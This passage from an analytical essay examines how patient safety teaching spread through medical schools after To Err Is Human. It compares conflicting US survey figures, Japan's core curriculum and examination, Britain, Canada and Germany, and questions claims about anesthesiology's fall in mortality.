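| Classes of 2007 and 2008 | Kane and colleagues | AAMC course database, 125 US schools | Does the school list "patient safety" in any course? | 10.4% |
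| 2007–08 | American Medical News | 126 schools, for the LCME | Does at least one required course include patient safety? | About 67% |
| 2010 | Lucian Leape Institute | The Institute's expert group | Which schools have begun the recommended changes? | 23 named |
| Spring 2012 | Teigland and colleagues | Students at one US school, 450 taking part | Have you had any exposure to patient safety? | 79% |
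| 2012 | Jain and colleagues | 99 clerkship directors, North America | Does the school teach a safety curriculum? | 45.6% |

### Why the counts run from 10 to 67 percent

The lowest and highest figures both describe schools in about 2007–08, so changes over time can't explain the spread. The schools were probably doing much the same things, but the researchers counted them by different rules.

East Tennessee State University's *Health Care Quality Improvement* (2019) lists the medical school's teaching on quality and safety. First-year students had two sessions on medical errors and apologies in a general course called Doctoring I. Second-year students discussed a case on patient safety and quality after completing several online modules from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. The university planned to add safety to its interprofessional teaching the following year.

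If the LCME had asked whether a required course included patient safety, the dean's office could easily have said yes. A clerkship director asked about an explicit curriculum might have said yes or no. The teaching was planned and recurred in more than one year, but it was spread across courses with other names, and the director might not have known about the first-year sessions. The results of searching the AAMC's database would have depended on what the school had entered. A search for "patient safety" would have found the second-year case discussion, but none of the search terms that Kane and colleagues named would have found a session called "Medical errors and apologies".

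The three figures are therefore compatible. If the percentages all applied to 126 schools, about 84 schools touched on safety in a required course, about 32 had what a clerkship director would call a curriculum, and 13 used the phrase in the database. The smaller groups probably overlap heavily with the larger ones, but nobody can check this from the percentages alone, and the 2006 survey included Canadian schools.

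The clerkship directors' answers are the most useful for judging whether safety had become a regular part of medical education. The LCME's figure is better for the more modest question of whether a school's students were likely to have heard of the subject in a required course. The database figure is the weakest because it depends so much on how schools filled in their entries. Unfortunately, people sometimes quote it as the share of schools that taught patient safety.

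### How long it took

Any statement about the delay depends on which definition one uses.

| Milestone | Evidence | Time since November 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one school has a required session on errors | New York Medical College, 2000–01 | About a year |
| The phrase "patient safety" appears in the course database | Class of 2004 | Four and a half years at most |
| A quarter of schools have an explicit curriculum | Clerkship directors, 2006 | About seven years |
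| Most schools include safety in a required course | LCME questionnaire, 2007–08 | Eight years or less |
| Half of schools have a curriculum | Not reached in the 2012 survey | Probably more than 12 years |
| Most directors are satisfied with students' competence | 20 percent in 2012 | More than 12 years |

The eight years are an upper limit, because the share of schools that touched on safety may have passed half well before 2007. Some schools may also have covered the topic before the report, perhaps under ethics or malpractice.

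In the two surveys of clerkship directors, the share rose by about 3.4 percentage points a year from 2006 to 2012. If it had risen at that rate throughout, it would have started from zero around the end of 1998, close to the date of the report, passed half in about 2013 and reached every school in 2028. But two surveys aren't enough to tell whether adoption followed a straight line. New practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again among the last to adopt them.

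None of the surveys can show how much of the growth the report caused, because by 2006 schools had also heard from the AAMC, the ACGME and the Institute's later committees. The textbook citations do show that the report reached some writers of teaching material.

### What the respondents blamed

In 2012 the clerkship directors most often named lack of faculty time as a barrier to teaching patient safety (78.1 percent), followed by lack of trained faculty (65.3 percent). Only 38.0 percent named the lack of a mandate from the dean's office. Between 71 and 73 directors answered each question.

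These are opinions about causes, and the percentages mix schools that had a curriculum with schools that did not. Of the 99 directors, 41 had reported a curriculum, which leaves at most 58 from schools without one. At least 13 of the directors who answered about barriers must therefore have come from schools that had already overcome them, at least in part. Showing that a shortage of time delayed adoption would require evidence that schools with less faculty time adopted later.

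Directors are also likely to cite a lack of time whatever the new topic is. Nash pointed out that his own school gave ten lectures on the heart muscle cell and could manage with six. In his view the time existed, but somebody had to decide to take it from another subject. In most schools only the dean or a curriculum committee can do that, so some directors who blamed a lack of time may actually have lacked a mandate. The ranking of the three barriers is therefore not a reliable ranking of causes.

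Other sources also describe a shortage of trained teachers. Nash called it the main problem in 2010, and the Lucian Leape Institute wrote that relatively few faculty could teach the subject. The Institute also wrote that colleagues and department chairs often didn't value such teaching, and that students might be ignored or put down when they tried to apply what they had learned. According to Henry, most of Emory's faculty had not studied safety during their own training. By 2010, five universities offered master's degrees in quality and safety, partly to produce teachers. Teigland and colleagues hoped that young doctors who had learned about safety in residency would go on to teach it, which seems plausible but would take years.

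Students' attitudes were probably not an obstacle to teaching patient safety. At the University of North Carolina, 91 percent of students who answered a survey rated knowledge of patient safety as at least as important as basic science, though those who answered may have been the most interested. They wanted to learn from doctors' accounts of real mistakes, not from lectures or online modules. Wendy Madigosky, who directed a foundation course at the University of Colorado, told American Medical News that the subject could feel abstract to students who had not yet worked with patients. This is a difficulty for schools that teach safety only in the first two years.

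Some of the proposed explanations have been partly tested. In 2000 most clerkship directors said that they would teach more about drug injuries if someone gave them the materials. By 2010 much more was available free. The World Health Organization had published a curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's online school had chapters on 204 campuses in 41 American states and 26 other countries. By 2012 the share of directors reporting a curriculum had nearly doubled, so free materials may have helped, but it was still below half. Either materials had not been the main obstacle, or directors had overestimated what they would do with them.

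The Georgetown researchers blamed the licensing examinations, which at the time put little emphasis on clinical pharmacology and drug reactions, giving faculty little reason to teach them. The Lucian Leape Institute blamed both the examinations and the LCME's standards. Both explanations are reasonable, since schools respond to examinations and accreditors, but neither group showed that the examinations or standards had slowed change at the schools.

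Experts told American Medical News in 2010 that residency programs were further ahead than medical schools in teaching patient safety. The ACGME had requirements that touched on safety and the LCME did not, but this may not explain the difference. Residencies were already ahead in the spring of 2000, only a year after the ACGME introduced its competencies. That spring, 64 percent of residencies had lectures on adverse drug reactions and 16 percent of clerkships had lectures on adverse drug events, although the two questions were not identical. Residents also write drug orders every day, so their teachers have a reason to discuss drug injuries whatever the accreditor requires.

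## Japan and other countries where safety entered the curriculum differently

In Japan, patient safety reached most medical schools within about six years of becoming a public issue. Two hospital accidents at the start of 1999 had alarmed the country ten months before *To Err Is Human* came out, and the education ministry was about to write a core curriculum for all medical schools. But in 2010, more than a third of the schools that gave figures in a national survey spent less than five hours on the subject.

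### Two accidents in early 1999

In January 1999, staff at Yokohama City University Hospital confused two patients, one due for heart surgery and the other for lung surgery, and each underwent the other's operation. The same kind of error sent Joan Morris to another patient's heart procedure. In February, a nurse at Hiroo General Hospital, a respected government hospital in Tokyo, injected a patient with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic that another nurse had left on the cart, having mistaken it for the blood thinner heparin. The patient died immediately. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against nurses and doctors in both cases, according to *Patient safety education at Japanese medical schools* (Maeda, Kamishiraki and Starkey, 2012).

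*Doctor as criminal* (Starkey and Maeda, 2010) contrasts the United States, where research and institutions put medical error on the agenda, with Japan, where the mass media did so by covering the Hiroo case. The Japanese accidents were sudden, harmful and tied to particular places, so they fit the strict definition of a focusing event much better than a planned report does. But *Measuring hospital-wide activity volume for patient safety and infection control*, a study of Japanese hospitals, names two drivers of hospitals' safety work, the surgical mix-up and the start of outside accreditation in 1997.

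Koizumi (2010), in *Medical Safety Education*, describes how further reports of other drug mix-ups and of cover-ups turned safety into a social problem. Malpractice suits rose, as did prosecutions of health workers after fatal errors. The health ministry published a set of safety measures in 2002, and from 2004 the law required university hospitals and similar hospitals to report adverse events to a national body. Kohara, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Patient Safety Awareness Between Medical School Freshmen*, cite both the accidents and the Institute of Medicine's figure of 98,000 deaths to explain the concern about safety, so the American report may have had some influence in Japan too.

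### A reform that had already begun

Reform of Japanese medical education began before the accidents. A national council on universities called for changes in October 1998, three months before the Yokohama mix-up, and in March 2000 the education ministry appointed an expert panel to work out the details for medicine and dentistry. The panel's report, *Measures to Improve Medical and Dental Education in the 21st Century* (2001), criticized courses crammed with facts, wide differences between schools, divisions between departments, students who only watched in hospital, and too little effort to improve teaching. It did not list accidents among these problems, but it recommended that schools teach safety management throughout the six-year degree, along with communication, ethics and the handling of information.

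The report introduced the Model Core Curriculum, a list of what every student should have learned by graduation. The panel strongly urged schools to respect it as a guideline but let them decide which courses would cover it. The panel designed the core to fill about two-thirds of the existing required credits and suggested how many credits most parts needed. It suggested none for attitudes and habits of thought, the part where its outline placed safe care, so a school could follow the guideline and spend only an hour on safety.

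An examination gave the guideline more force. Since December 2005, students at all 80 schools have taken a common test, based on the core curriculum, before they begin clinical work. It combines a computer test of knowledge with a practical test of skills and attitudes. Morimoto (2014), in *Medical Safety Education*, explains that schools design their courses to cover the listed items and that students study what they need to pass. The items include confirming a patient's full name before an examination and reporting an adverse event to a supervisor at once. The American licensing examination creates a similar incentive, but the Japanese test comes earlier, just before students start work in which they could harm a patient.

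A second ministry panel reviewed the curriculum in its *First Report* (2006). The curriculum already required students to explain when accidents were likely to happen and to learn how to respond to one. The panel wanted them to learn prevention as well, including double checks and checklists, before their clinical training. According to Koizumi, the revised curriculum of 2007 made safety one of four basic topics, with 15 specific objectives. Maeda and colleagues date the revision to 2008 and say safety entered the core curriculum then, but it had entered several years earlier. The difference matters because most schools already said they taught safety before the revision.

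### How many schools taught it, and for how long

The best count comes from the association of medical school deans, which asked all 80 schools whether they taught medical safety. Sixty-nine said yes, eight were considering it and three said no, according to the association's 2005 white paper, as reported in *Medical Safety Education* (Matsuoka, 2006). These answers probably date from November 2004, as other figures in the white paper do. The common examination had not officially begun by then, but schools had known since 2001 that it was coming.

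| Year described | Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Matsuoka | All 80 schools | 32 had a separate subject on medical safety |
| About 2004 | Matsuoka | All 80 schools | 69 taught safety in some form |
| 2010 | Maeda and colleagues | 48 of 80 schools | 47 taught safety; 14 had a required course devoted to it |
| 2011 | Homma | 48 of 53 national medical and dental schools | Average of 10.3 class periods, ranging from 1 to 28 |

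Maeda and colleagues mailed their questionnaire to every dean in April 2010 and asked them to pass it to the person in charge of safety teaching. Forty-eight schools (60 percent) replied, and all but one taught safety, which gives the often quoted 98 percent. Their article doesn't say when each school started teaching it.

If none of the 32 schools that didn't reply taught safety, the share would be 59 percent. Maeda and colleagues admitted that schools without such teaching were probably less likely to respond, and concluded that the true figure was probably above 60 percent. The deans' earlier count allows a better estimate. Even if all 48 schools that replied in 2010 were among the 69 that reported teaching safety in that count, the other 21 must be among the 32 that didn't reply. Unless schools had dropped the subject, between 86 and 99 percent taught it by 2010.

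The question in both surveys was loose, much like the one two-thirds of American schools answered yes to in 2007–08. By that measure, Japan was several years ahead of the United States.

The schools that did not reply matter more for the figures on hours, because a school with little teaching to report has less reason to fill in a form. Among those that replied, public schools averaged 9.6 hours over the whole degree and private schools 8.1. Of the 44 schools that gave a figure, 17 reported less than five hours, and few schools taught more than 20. Maeda and colleagues thought that 22.5 hours, one standard unit of Japanese university teaching, was the least that could cover the subject.

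All 47 schools taught patient safety through lectures. Nineteen (40 percent) also held group discussions, seven (15 percent) used simulation, and five used role-play. A companion survey, *Patient safety education at Japanese nursing schools*, found that nursing schools also relied on lectures, though about half used group discussion.

The list of topics shows the influence of the courts. Of the 47 medical schools, 37 taught students about criminal prosecution and 38 about civil liability. Thirty-eight covered human factors and 36 covered theories such as the Swiss cheese model, so students heard that systems cause errors. But only 11 schools taught root cause analysis, which meant that most did not teach students how to investigate an error. Maeda and colleagues suspected that schools had too few teachers who could teach the method. They thought schools taught prosecution because of concern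 about its legal consequences, which is understandable where a medication error could lead to a suspended prison sentence for both the doctor and the head of the department.

Maeda and colleagues did not report who gave the lectures, but Homma (2018) did, in *Medical Safety Education*, using a survey of national universities. In 2011, the people who ran safety in the university hospitals taught about 3 of the average 10.3 class periods. More than half the periods fell in the fourth year. If a class period lasted 90 minutes, the average was about 15 hours, well above the 9.6 hours that Maeda and colleagues found at public schools. The difference is probably because Homma's group counted more topics, including infection control, which took up the most time. Human factors and quality improvement got little. Only 30 percent of the hospital safety managers sat on the committee that planned the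 curriculum. Homma blamed this and the lack of detailed national guidance for the large differences between schools.

### Britain

Patient safety teaching developed slowly in Britain, even though the country had a scandal, a government report and a regulator with authority over medical schools. The scandal concerned heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where an anesthetist had raised concerns for years. In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, struck off a surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, a professor of law, reported in July 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died at the hospital between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit.

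While the inquiry was under way, the government published *An Organisation with a Memory* in June 2000. It estimated that adverse events affected about one hospital admission in ten, or some 850,000 a year, and argued that the health service failed to learn from them. It took a similar approach to *To Err Is Human*.

The GMC also sets the outcomes that medical graduates must achieve. It first issued them in 1993, as *Tomorrow's Doctors*, to cut overloaded courses down to a core (Fukuda, 2014, *Core Curriculum in Medical Education*). The 2009 edition required graduates to understand how errors can happen in practice and to apply the principles of risk management. The 2018 version, *Outcomes for Graduates*, has a section on patient safety and quality improvement.

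Six years after the 2009 edition, the General Medical Council and Medical Schools Council's *First, do no harm* (2015) described the results. Teachers and conference delegates reported that schools often covered the main ideas of safety only implicitly, as part of training in clinical methods. Students could easily conclude that safe practice meant managing their own behavior and pursuing personal perfection, the belief that Leape had criticized in 1994. Some schools had gone further. Imperial College London and Plymouth taught safety across all five years, and Aberdeen introduced it early and returned to it as students gained experience. The GMC planned to ask every school about its safety teaching in that year's annual returns, so it apparently did not yet know what all of them taught.

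The two councils wrote that people commonly trace both the safety movement and the case for teaching it to *To Err Is Human*, and they did not present Bristol as the origin of this teaching. They also cited a later review for the English health service by Berwick, who had helped to write the American report. He recommended that all health professionals master the science of safety from their initial training onwards. Bristol may have had less effect on teaching because it seemed to be about surgeons with poor results and managers who ignored warnings, and the natural remedy for that was closer supervision of doctors.

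### Canada and Germany

Canada's route was closer to the American one. In 2002 a national committee published a safety strategy, *Building a Safer System*, whose title nearly repeats the subtitle of *To Err Is Human*. The federal government set up the Canadian Patient Safety Institute at the end of 2003. A few months later Ross Baker, Peter Norton and colleagues published a record review modeled on the New York study. They found adverse events in 7.5 percent of admissions in 2000 and estimated that 9,250 to 23,750 patients a year died from preventable ones. Because the institute already existed, the estimate may have strengthened the Canadian effort but did not start it.

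In 2008 the institute issued *The Safety Competencies*, which covered safety culture, teamwork, communication, managing risks, human factors, and responding to adverse events. Schools did not have to follow it. The LCME accredited Canadian medical schools jointly with a Canadian committee, so they faced much the same pressure as American schools. The 2006 survey of clerkship directors combined the two countries, so it can't show whether Canada was ahead.

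In 2013 Liane Ginsburg, Deborah Tregunno and Peter Norton reported a survey of about 4,500 new Canadian doctors, nurses and pharmacists on what they thought they had learned about patient safety. All three groups were most confident about communicating with patients and colleagues, and they generally felt surer of what they had learned in clinical settings than in class. The survey measured confidence, and a graduate who has never had to report a senior colleague's error may overestimate her readiness to do so.

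Germany shows that a national list can do little alone. Its 2015 catalogue of learning objectives for medical students included 13 on patient safety, but schools did not have to adopt it. *Patient safety in undergraduate medical education*, an account of new teaching at Hamburg's university hospital, reports that the term "patient safety" did not appear in Hamburg's own catalogue for the clinical years.

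### Separating the accidents from the ministry

In Japan, the accidents, the press coverage and the ministry's rewriting of the curriculum, which was already under way, all fell within about two years. The national figures can't show which of these persuaded schools to teach patient safety, but differences between schools offer some clues.

Maeda and colleagues had expected public schools to follow the ministry's guideline sooner than private ones. They found no difference in how many taught safety or for how long, and suggested that public pressure might matter more than guidelines. This argument is weak because the common examination applied to both kinds of school, and a moderate difference could have gone undetected with only 17 private schools in the sample. Public schools also taught some practical habits much more often. Seventeen of 31 taught students to read back verbal orders, compared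 with one of 16 private schools.

One school's record is better evidence that the accidents influenced teaching. Every school had the same guideline, but Yokohama City University, whose hospital had mixed up the two patients, reported 33 hours of safety teaching in 2005, 45 in 2007 and 52.5 in 2009, the most in the country. No other school had as strong a reason to teach safety. The ministry's guideline probably explains why schools with no accident of their own taught safety at all, and the accident explains why Yokohama taught so much.

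Britain had both an accident and a central authority, but its schools were still teaching safety implicitly in 2015, which is evidence that the two are not enough to bring about explicit teaching. The GMC's outcomes described graduates in broad terms, whereas Japan had a common examination with specific safety items. That may be why Japanese schools moved sooner, but Japan's accidents were also more recent and simpler. Germany had a list that schools were not required to follow. The comparison suggests that a requirement works better when students have to pass a test on it, but it can't establish this because the four countries had different laws, hospitals and surveys.

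These changes did not make the teaching deep. *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee physicians* (Kirkman, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2015) reviewed published courses and found that they generally improved knowledge, attitudes and skills, though it was unclear whether the gains lasted. A few hours of lectures may do less than these courses, which had been designed and evaluated. In 2024 Kohara and colleagues wrote that safety curricula in Japan still varied widely between schools and that many universities did not teach safety until the third or fourth year. Yet 96 percent of the new medical students in their survey wanted to learn more about safety, compared with 34 percent of high school students of about the same age.

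In *Developing and validating patient safety sessions in Japanese medical education*, Shimizu, Morishita and colleagues (2026) described undergraduate teaching as still limited after the core curriculum was revised again in 2022. They called it largely lecture-based, but their evidence was the 2010 survey. They also wrote four model sessions, on human error, incident reporting, root cause analysis and conflict with patients, and asked specialists at national university hospitals to judge them. The 36 who replied approved all four in a single round. Their most common concern was that the people who would teach the sessions did not know how.

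## Anesthesiology's safety movement before 1999

American anesthesiologists changed how they worked more than ten years before *To Err Is Human*, which also changed what their residents learned. No national report had counted their errors, and they had no ministry like Japan's, which could write patient safety into the curriculum of every medical school.

### Forty-seven interviews

Many of the drugs that keep a patient unconscious and still during surgery also weaken or stop breathing, so the anesthesiologist has to use a machine to breathe for the patient. For decades, researchers studied the dangers of anesthesia by counting deaths. Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues studied how errors happened, whether or not they harmed the patient.

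*Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) adapted the critical-incident technique, a method already used in aviation. It drew on 47 interviews with staff and resident anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital, who described 359 preventable incidents. The details of each incident were sorted into 23 categories and analyzed by computer for patterns. Human error was involved in 82 percent of the incidents, and outright equipment failure made up 14 percent. The incidents included loose breathing hoses, accidental changes in gas flow, and syringe mix-ups.

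The rule for including an incident partly shaped that result. Cooper's team counted an incident only if the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or equipment had stopped working normally, and left out doubtful cases. The 82 percent is therefore a share of preventable mishaps. It doesn't show how often anesthetists made errors, because nobody knew what fraction of their mishaps they remembered or chose to report.

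Poor equipment design, inexperience, haste, distraction and poor communication had contributed to many of the human errors. In early results from a second hospital, handing a patient over to a relieving colleague caused as many incidents as it uncovered, which was strikingly different from the first hospital's experience. Cooper's team suspected that the two hospitals handed over patients differently, and advised a careful transfer of information.

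Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984), in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, extended the work to 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse anesthetists, who described more than 1,000 incidents. According to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*, at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied involved mental errors by people who were paying full attention. Telling anesthetists to be more vigilant would not have prevented those errors. Leape made the same argument to the rest of medicine ten years later.

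One of the four hospitals in the larger study was New England Deaconess in Boston, where Ellison Pierce was chair of anesthesia. In *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, Pierce called the research "the first useful mirror for clinicians to reflect on their practice" and one of a few pivotal events behind the specialty's later success. He was not a neutral judge, but he was in a good position to know what had influenced him.

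### Premiums and a television program

Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to study their accidents. According to Medical Economics, nearly 8 percent of closed malpractice claims in 1970 were against them, although they made up about 4 percent of physicians. About 64 percent of the claims from this period involved death or permanent disability. By 1985 the average anesthesiologist paid $18,112 a year for insurance. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, recalled that insurance had been at risk of becoming unavailable, and that this had spurred even ordinary clinicians to act.

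On April 22, 1982, the ABC program *20/20* broadcast a segment called "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". Pierce (2007) quotes the opening in *Looking Back*. The announcer advised viewers to avoid anesthesia if they could. He said it was safe most of the time, but blamed human error, carelessness and a critical shortage of anesthesiologists for the harm. The program then showed scenes of patients who had suffered accidents. Curling (2015) wrote that the program caused a "crisis in confidence" in the specialty, in a column for the American Society of Anesthesiologists titled *The most feared medical specialty?*

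The program paired an annual national total with the cases of individual victims, as the Institute of Medicine would do 17 years later. The total was rough because it combined deaths with brain damage, and researchers disagreed widely even about the number of deaths.

Pierce had been collecting notes and clippings on the subject for twenty years, since he had to give a lecture on "anesthesia accidents" as a junior faculty member in 1962, according to APSF (2010). Unrecognized esophageal intubation worried him most. The anesthetist puts the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe without noticing, so the machine inflates the stomach and the patient gets no oxygen. Pierce was already committed to the issue when the program aired, and he went on to become president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists.

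### The Foundation, the insurer and the standards

Pierce and a small group of colleagues created the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in the fall of 1985. Its stated mission was "that no patient shall be harmed by anesthesia care". Doctors, nurses and equipment manufacturers took part. Gaba, the Foundation's secretary, thought this was its advantage over a professional society, because groups that disagreed about money or politics could agree on safety.

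The Foundation sent a free quarterly newsletter to every anesthesiologist and nurse anesthetist in the country. It also gave research grants, about $1.5 million in the first 13 years. By Gaba's count, these led "directly or indirectly" to 159 publications on subjects such as simulation, human performance, and carbon monoxide in breathing circuits. That is less than $10,000 a publication, though the count may be generous because it includes indirect results. Gaba thought the more important result was that a young doctor could now make a career of studying safety.

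The monitoring standards came from a different source, the company that insured the Harvard hospitals. Cooper's letter in PSQH, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, describes how James Holzer, the insurer's director of loss prevention, went to the hospitals' chiefs of anesthesia in the mid-1980s and implored them to deal with the causes of their claims. Doctors and insurers usually responded to claims by fighting them in court and lobbying for limits on payouts. The chiefs instead appointed a committee with a representative from each of six hospitals, plus Cooper.

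John Eichhorn, who chaired the committee, read the insurer's closed malpractice claims and found that the most important common problem was inadequate monitoring of patients. The committee therefore wrote a short list of minimum requirements, such as regular blood pressure readings and an anesthetist who stayed in the room throughout.

Most anesthesiologists already did these things, and Cooper explained that the committee had chosen them for that reason. It wanted to establish that a department could impose safety rules at all. The committee nearly split over leaving out pulse oximetry, which estimates the oxygen in the blood with a light sensor, usually on a finger. It omitted oximetry because it expected influential older doctors to resist.

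The Harvard standards appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1986, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists probably adopted national standards the same year. Cooper remembered the society following "a few years later", but Eichhorn (2025), in *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation*, dates the national standards to the Foundation's first year. Eichhorn was secretary of the society's standards committee and reported the adoption in the Foundation's newsletter in early 1987. The society later added pulse oximetry, and then capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Capnography directly addresses Pierce's worry, because a tube in the stomach returns almost no carbon dioxide.

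Eichhorn calls the national standards mandatory, while Gaba calls them voluntary but a de facto standard of care. The society could not close a department that ignored them, but a doctor who ignored them would have had trouble defending herself in a lawsuit. The threat of litigation, which discouraged doctors elsewhere from discussing errors, gave these standards much of their force.

The society also set up its own Closed Claims Project to study settled lawsuits from many insurers. Closed files are useful for studying rare disasters because lawyers have already collected the records and expert opinions, but they are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. In two groups of hospitals that the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse studied in the 1990s, anesthesia errors contributed to 14 deaths, and only three led to legal action within a year.

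*The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) attributes much of the progress to the same people leading the Foundation, the society's committees and the Closed Claims Project. Pierce started the society's standards committee while building the Foundation. Eichhorn wrote the Harvard standards, helped write the national ones and edited the newsletter that publicized them. Medical education had no comparable coordination, as the deans advising the AAMC complained in 2004.

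### How residents learned it

Residents learned the standards through their daily work, so no accreditor had to add a course. They had to stay in the room, record the patient's blood pressure and, later, watch the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings. These became habits because the job required them and the supervising doctors did the same. By the 2000s, every anesthesia textbook that Kane and colleagues examined covered safety, but residents had already been following the standards for years.

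Residents learned some safety lessons from the equipment, without any instruction. Gas hoses had connectors that would not fit the wrong outlet, so a resident could not attach nitrous oxide where oxygen belonged. Gaba describes these connectors as a classic case of an engineered safety device, and they are the kind of forcing function that Leape recommended to hospitals in 1994.

Routine monitoring doesn't prepare residents for crises they may never see in training, so anesthesiologists built simulators, first on computer screens and later with mannequins that breathed and had a pulse. Gaba and his colleagues at Stanford adapted the airlines' crew resource management into a course called Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management. A small group treats the mannequin in a mock operating room during a crisis, such as anaphylactic shock or an equipment failure, and then watches a video of what it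 did.

Gaba listed the advantages of simulation. An instructor can let an error run to its conclusion, whereas in a real operation a more capable doctor would have to step in. Different teams can face the same emergency, and everyone knows its true cause. Gaba had a financial interest because he had licensed simulation technology to a manufacturer, but these advantages are hard to dispute.

Few anesthesiologists had taken such a course. In 2000, when the specialty already had its reputation for safety, Gaba wrote that advanced simulation was available only to "a tiny minority" and that certification did not require continuing skills training or assessment.

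At Harvard, financial incentives again played a part. A later group of anesthesia chiefs took the one-day crisis course, liked it, and asked the insurer to reward doctors who attended. Anesthesiologists who take part in simulation and some briefer activities pay 35 percent less for malpractice insurance, according to Cooper. He adds that the hospitals' malpractice costs kept falling. The decline doesn't prove the course prevented injuries, because more careful doctors may also be more willing to attend. But the insurer presumably expects the discount to save it money on claims.

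Formal certification in patient safety came later and from outside the specialty, when the National Patient Safety Foundation formed a board in 2011 to certify professionals of any kind. APSF (2024) reports that nearly 850 students at one osteopathic school in Texas earned the credential in the three years after the school added the review course to its third-year curriculum. One of the article's two authors worked for the organization that sells the course.

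### How far deaths fell

The best-known evidence for the specialty's success comes from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human*. It reported that anesthesia mortality had fallen from two deaths per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, a 40- to 60-fold decline.

Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, tried to find the basis for the committee's claim, since its reference did not identify the underlying studies. He found 23 mortality rates from 21 investigators in the literature published since 1966. Estimates of deaths to which anesthesia had contributed ranged from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708. Only one study reported a rate near the committee's figure, 1 in 200,200, and it counted deaths for which anesthesia was solely responsible.

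That study used Harvard data and counted only deaths during surgery that were reported to the insurer. It included only patients in the two healthiest of the five classes that anesthesiologists use, which run from healthy patients to those not expected to survive a day. A reply printed with Keenan's *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* shows that the study also covered years both before and after the monitoring standards. Harvard's rate for these patients was therefore already low in a period mostly before the standards existed. Comparing this rate with a figure for all patients in the early 1980s would make it look as if safety had improved dramatically even if nothing had changed.

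Lagasse used his own data to show how much the definition mattered. The data covered 184,472 anesthetics given between 1992 and 1999 at a suburban and an urban hospital network. Panels of anesthesiologists reviewed all 347 deaths during a procedure or within two days of one.

| Source | Deaths counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lagasse | An anesthesia provider's error contributed (14 deaths) | 1 in 13,177 |
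| Lagasse | The error was a major contribution (4 deaths) | 1 in 46,118 |
| Lagasse | Healthier patients only, with legal action (1 death) | 1 in 126,711 |
| Harvard data | Healthier patients, during surgery, solely due to anesthesia | 1 in 200,200 |
| Institute of Medicine | "Anesthesia mortality", not further defined | 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 |

The first three rows describe the same hospitals in the same years. Lagasse wrote that even the single death in the third row would not have met the Harvard study's criteria. By that definition, his hospitals had no anesthesia deaths among 126,711 healthier patients, which is consistent with the Harvard figure of 1 in 200,200. But his results also show that the Harvard figure described a small part of the problem.

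Lagasse concluded that mortality had been roughly stable for decades, at about 1 in 13,000, and that the evidence didn't support the claimed decline. The first conclusion is weaker than the second. With only 14 deaths, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 24,000. The older studies used so many different definitions that comparing them could hide a real improvement as easily as create a false one. Lagasse also acknowledged that safer anesthesia may have encouraged surgeons to operate on sicker patients, which could keep the death rate level while care improved.

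Other reviews also find a decline, though a smaller one than the committee's. Davies and Strunin (1984), in *Anesthesia in 1984*, estimated that the risk of death directly attributable to anesthesia had fallen from 1 in 2,680 to about 1 in 10,000 over the previous 30 years. According to ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012), a 2012 review in the *Lancet* pooled 87 studies from around the world and found that anesthesia-related deaths fell from a high of 357 per million patients to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s, even though patients had become sicker. On this evidence, the risk fell by a factor of ten over several decades, to about 1 in 29,000, which is still well above the committee's figure.

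The committee's figure remained in use after the criticism. Joshi (2005) repeated it for readers in outpatient surgery three years after Lagasse's article. In 2025, Warner and Cole's *APSF 2000–2025* still described the improvement up to the turn of the century as "exponential".

### What monitoring can claim

Cooper reports that Eichhorn compared outcomes before and after the Harvard standards and credited the standards with substantially reducing injuries and payouts, though Eichhorn was assessing his own committee's work. Gaba, who was equally committed to patient safety, wrote in 2000 that no study had been large enough to prove that electrocardiography, pulse oximetry or capnography improved outcomes.

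By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 600,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of Lagasse's rate of 1 in 13,000. By the late 1980s, few American anesthesiologists would have agreed to leave half of those patients without a monitor.

The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on how the accidents happen. A loose hose or a tube in the esophagus kills by depriving the patient of oxygen over several minutes, and monitors give a warning while there is still time to act. They probably prevented many such accidents, but they could not have caused the decline that Davies and Strunin had measured by 1984. Better drugs, training and airway equipment are also plausible causes of later gains. *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* argues that safety science, beginning with Cooper's interviews, contributed far more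 than technology alone. The two are hard to separate, though, because the study of accidents led the Harvard committee to require monitoring.

Malpractice premiums are a second, indirect measure. After adjusting for inflation, the average anesthesiologist paid about 37 percent less in 2005 than in 1985, according to figures in Medical Economics. Premiums also depend on courts, state laws and the insurance market, but the drop is consistent with a decline in severe injuries.

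Gaba described progress on safety as a glass "still only half full". He wrote that patients still died or suffered brain damage after esophageal intubation, even with modern monitors in place. He also had reliable accounts of anesthetists leaving paralyzed patients alone in the room, which broke the most basic rule in the standards.

### Was there a focusing event?

Anesthesiology is a good example of change without a national report, though the specialty did have a shock in the 1982 broadcast. In some ways, the broadcast fits the definition of a focusing event better than *To Err Is Human* does. It surprised the specialty, and no safety advocate had planned it. Like the report, it revealed harm spread across the country rather than concentrated in one place or community.

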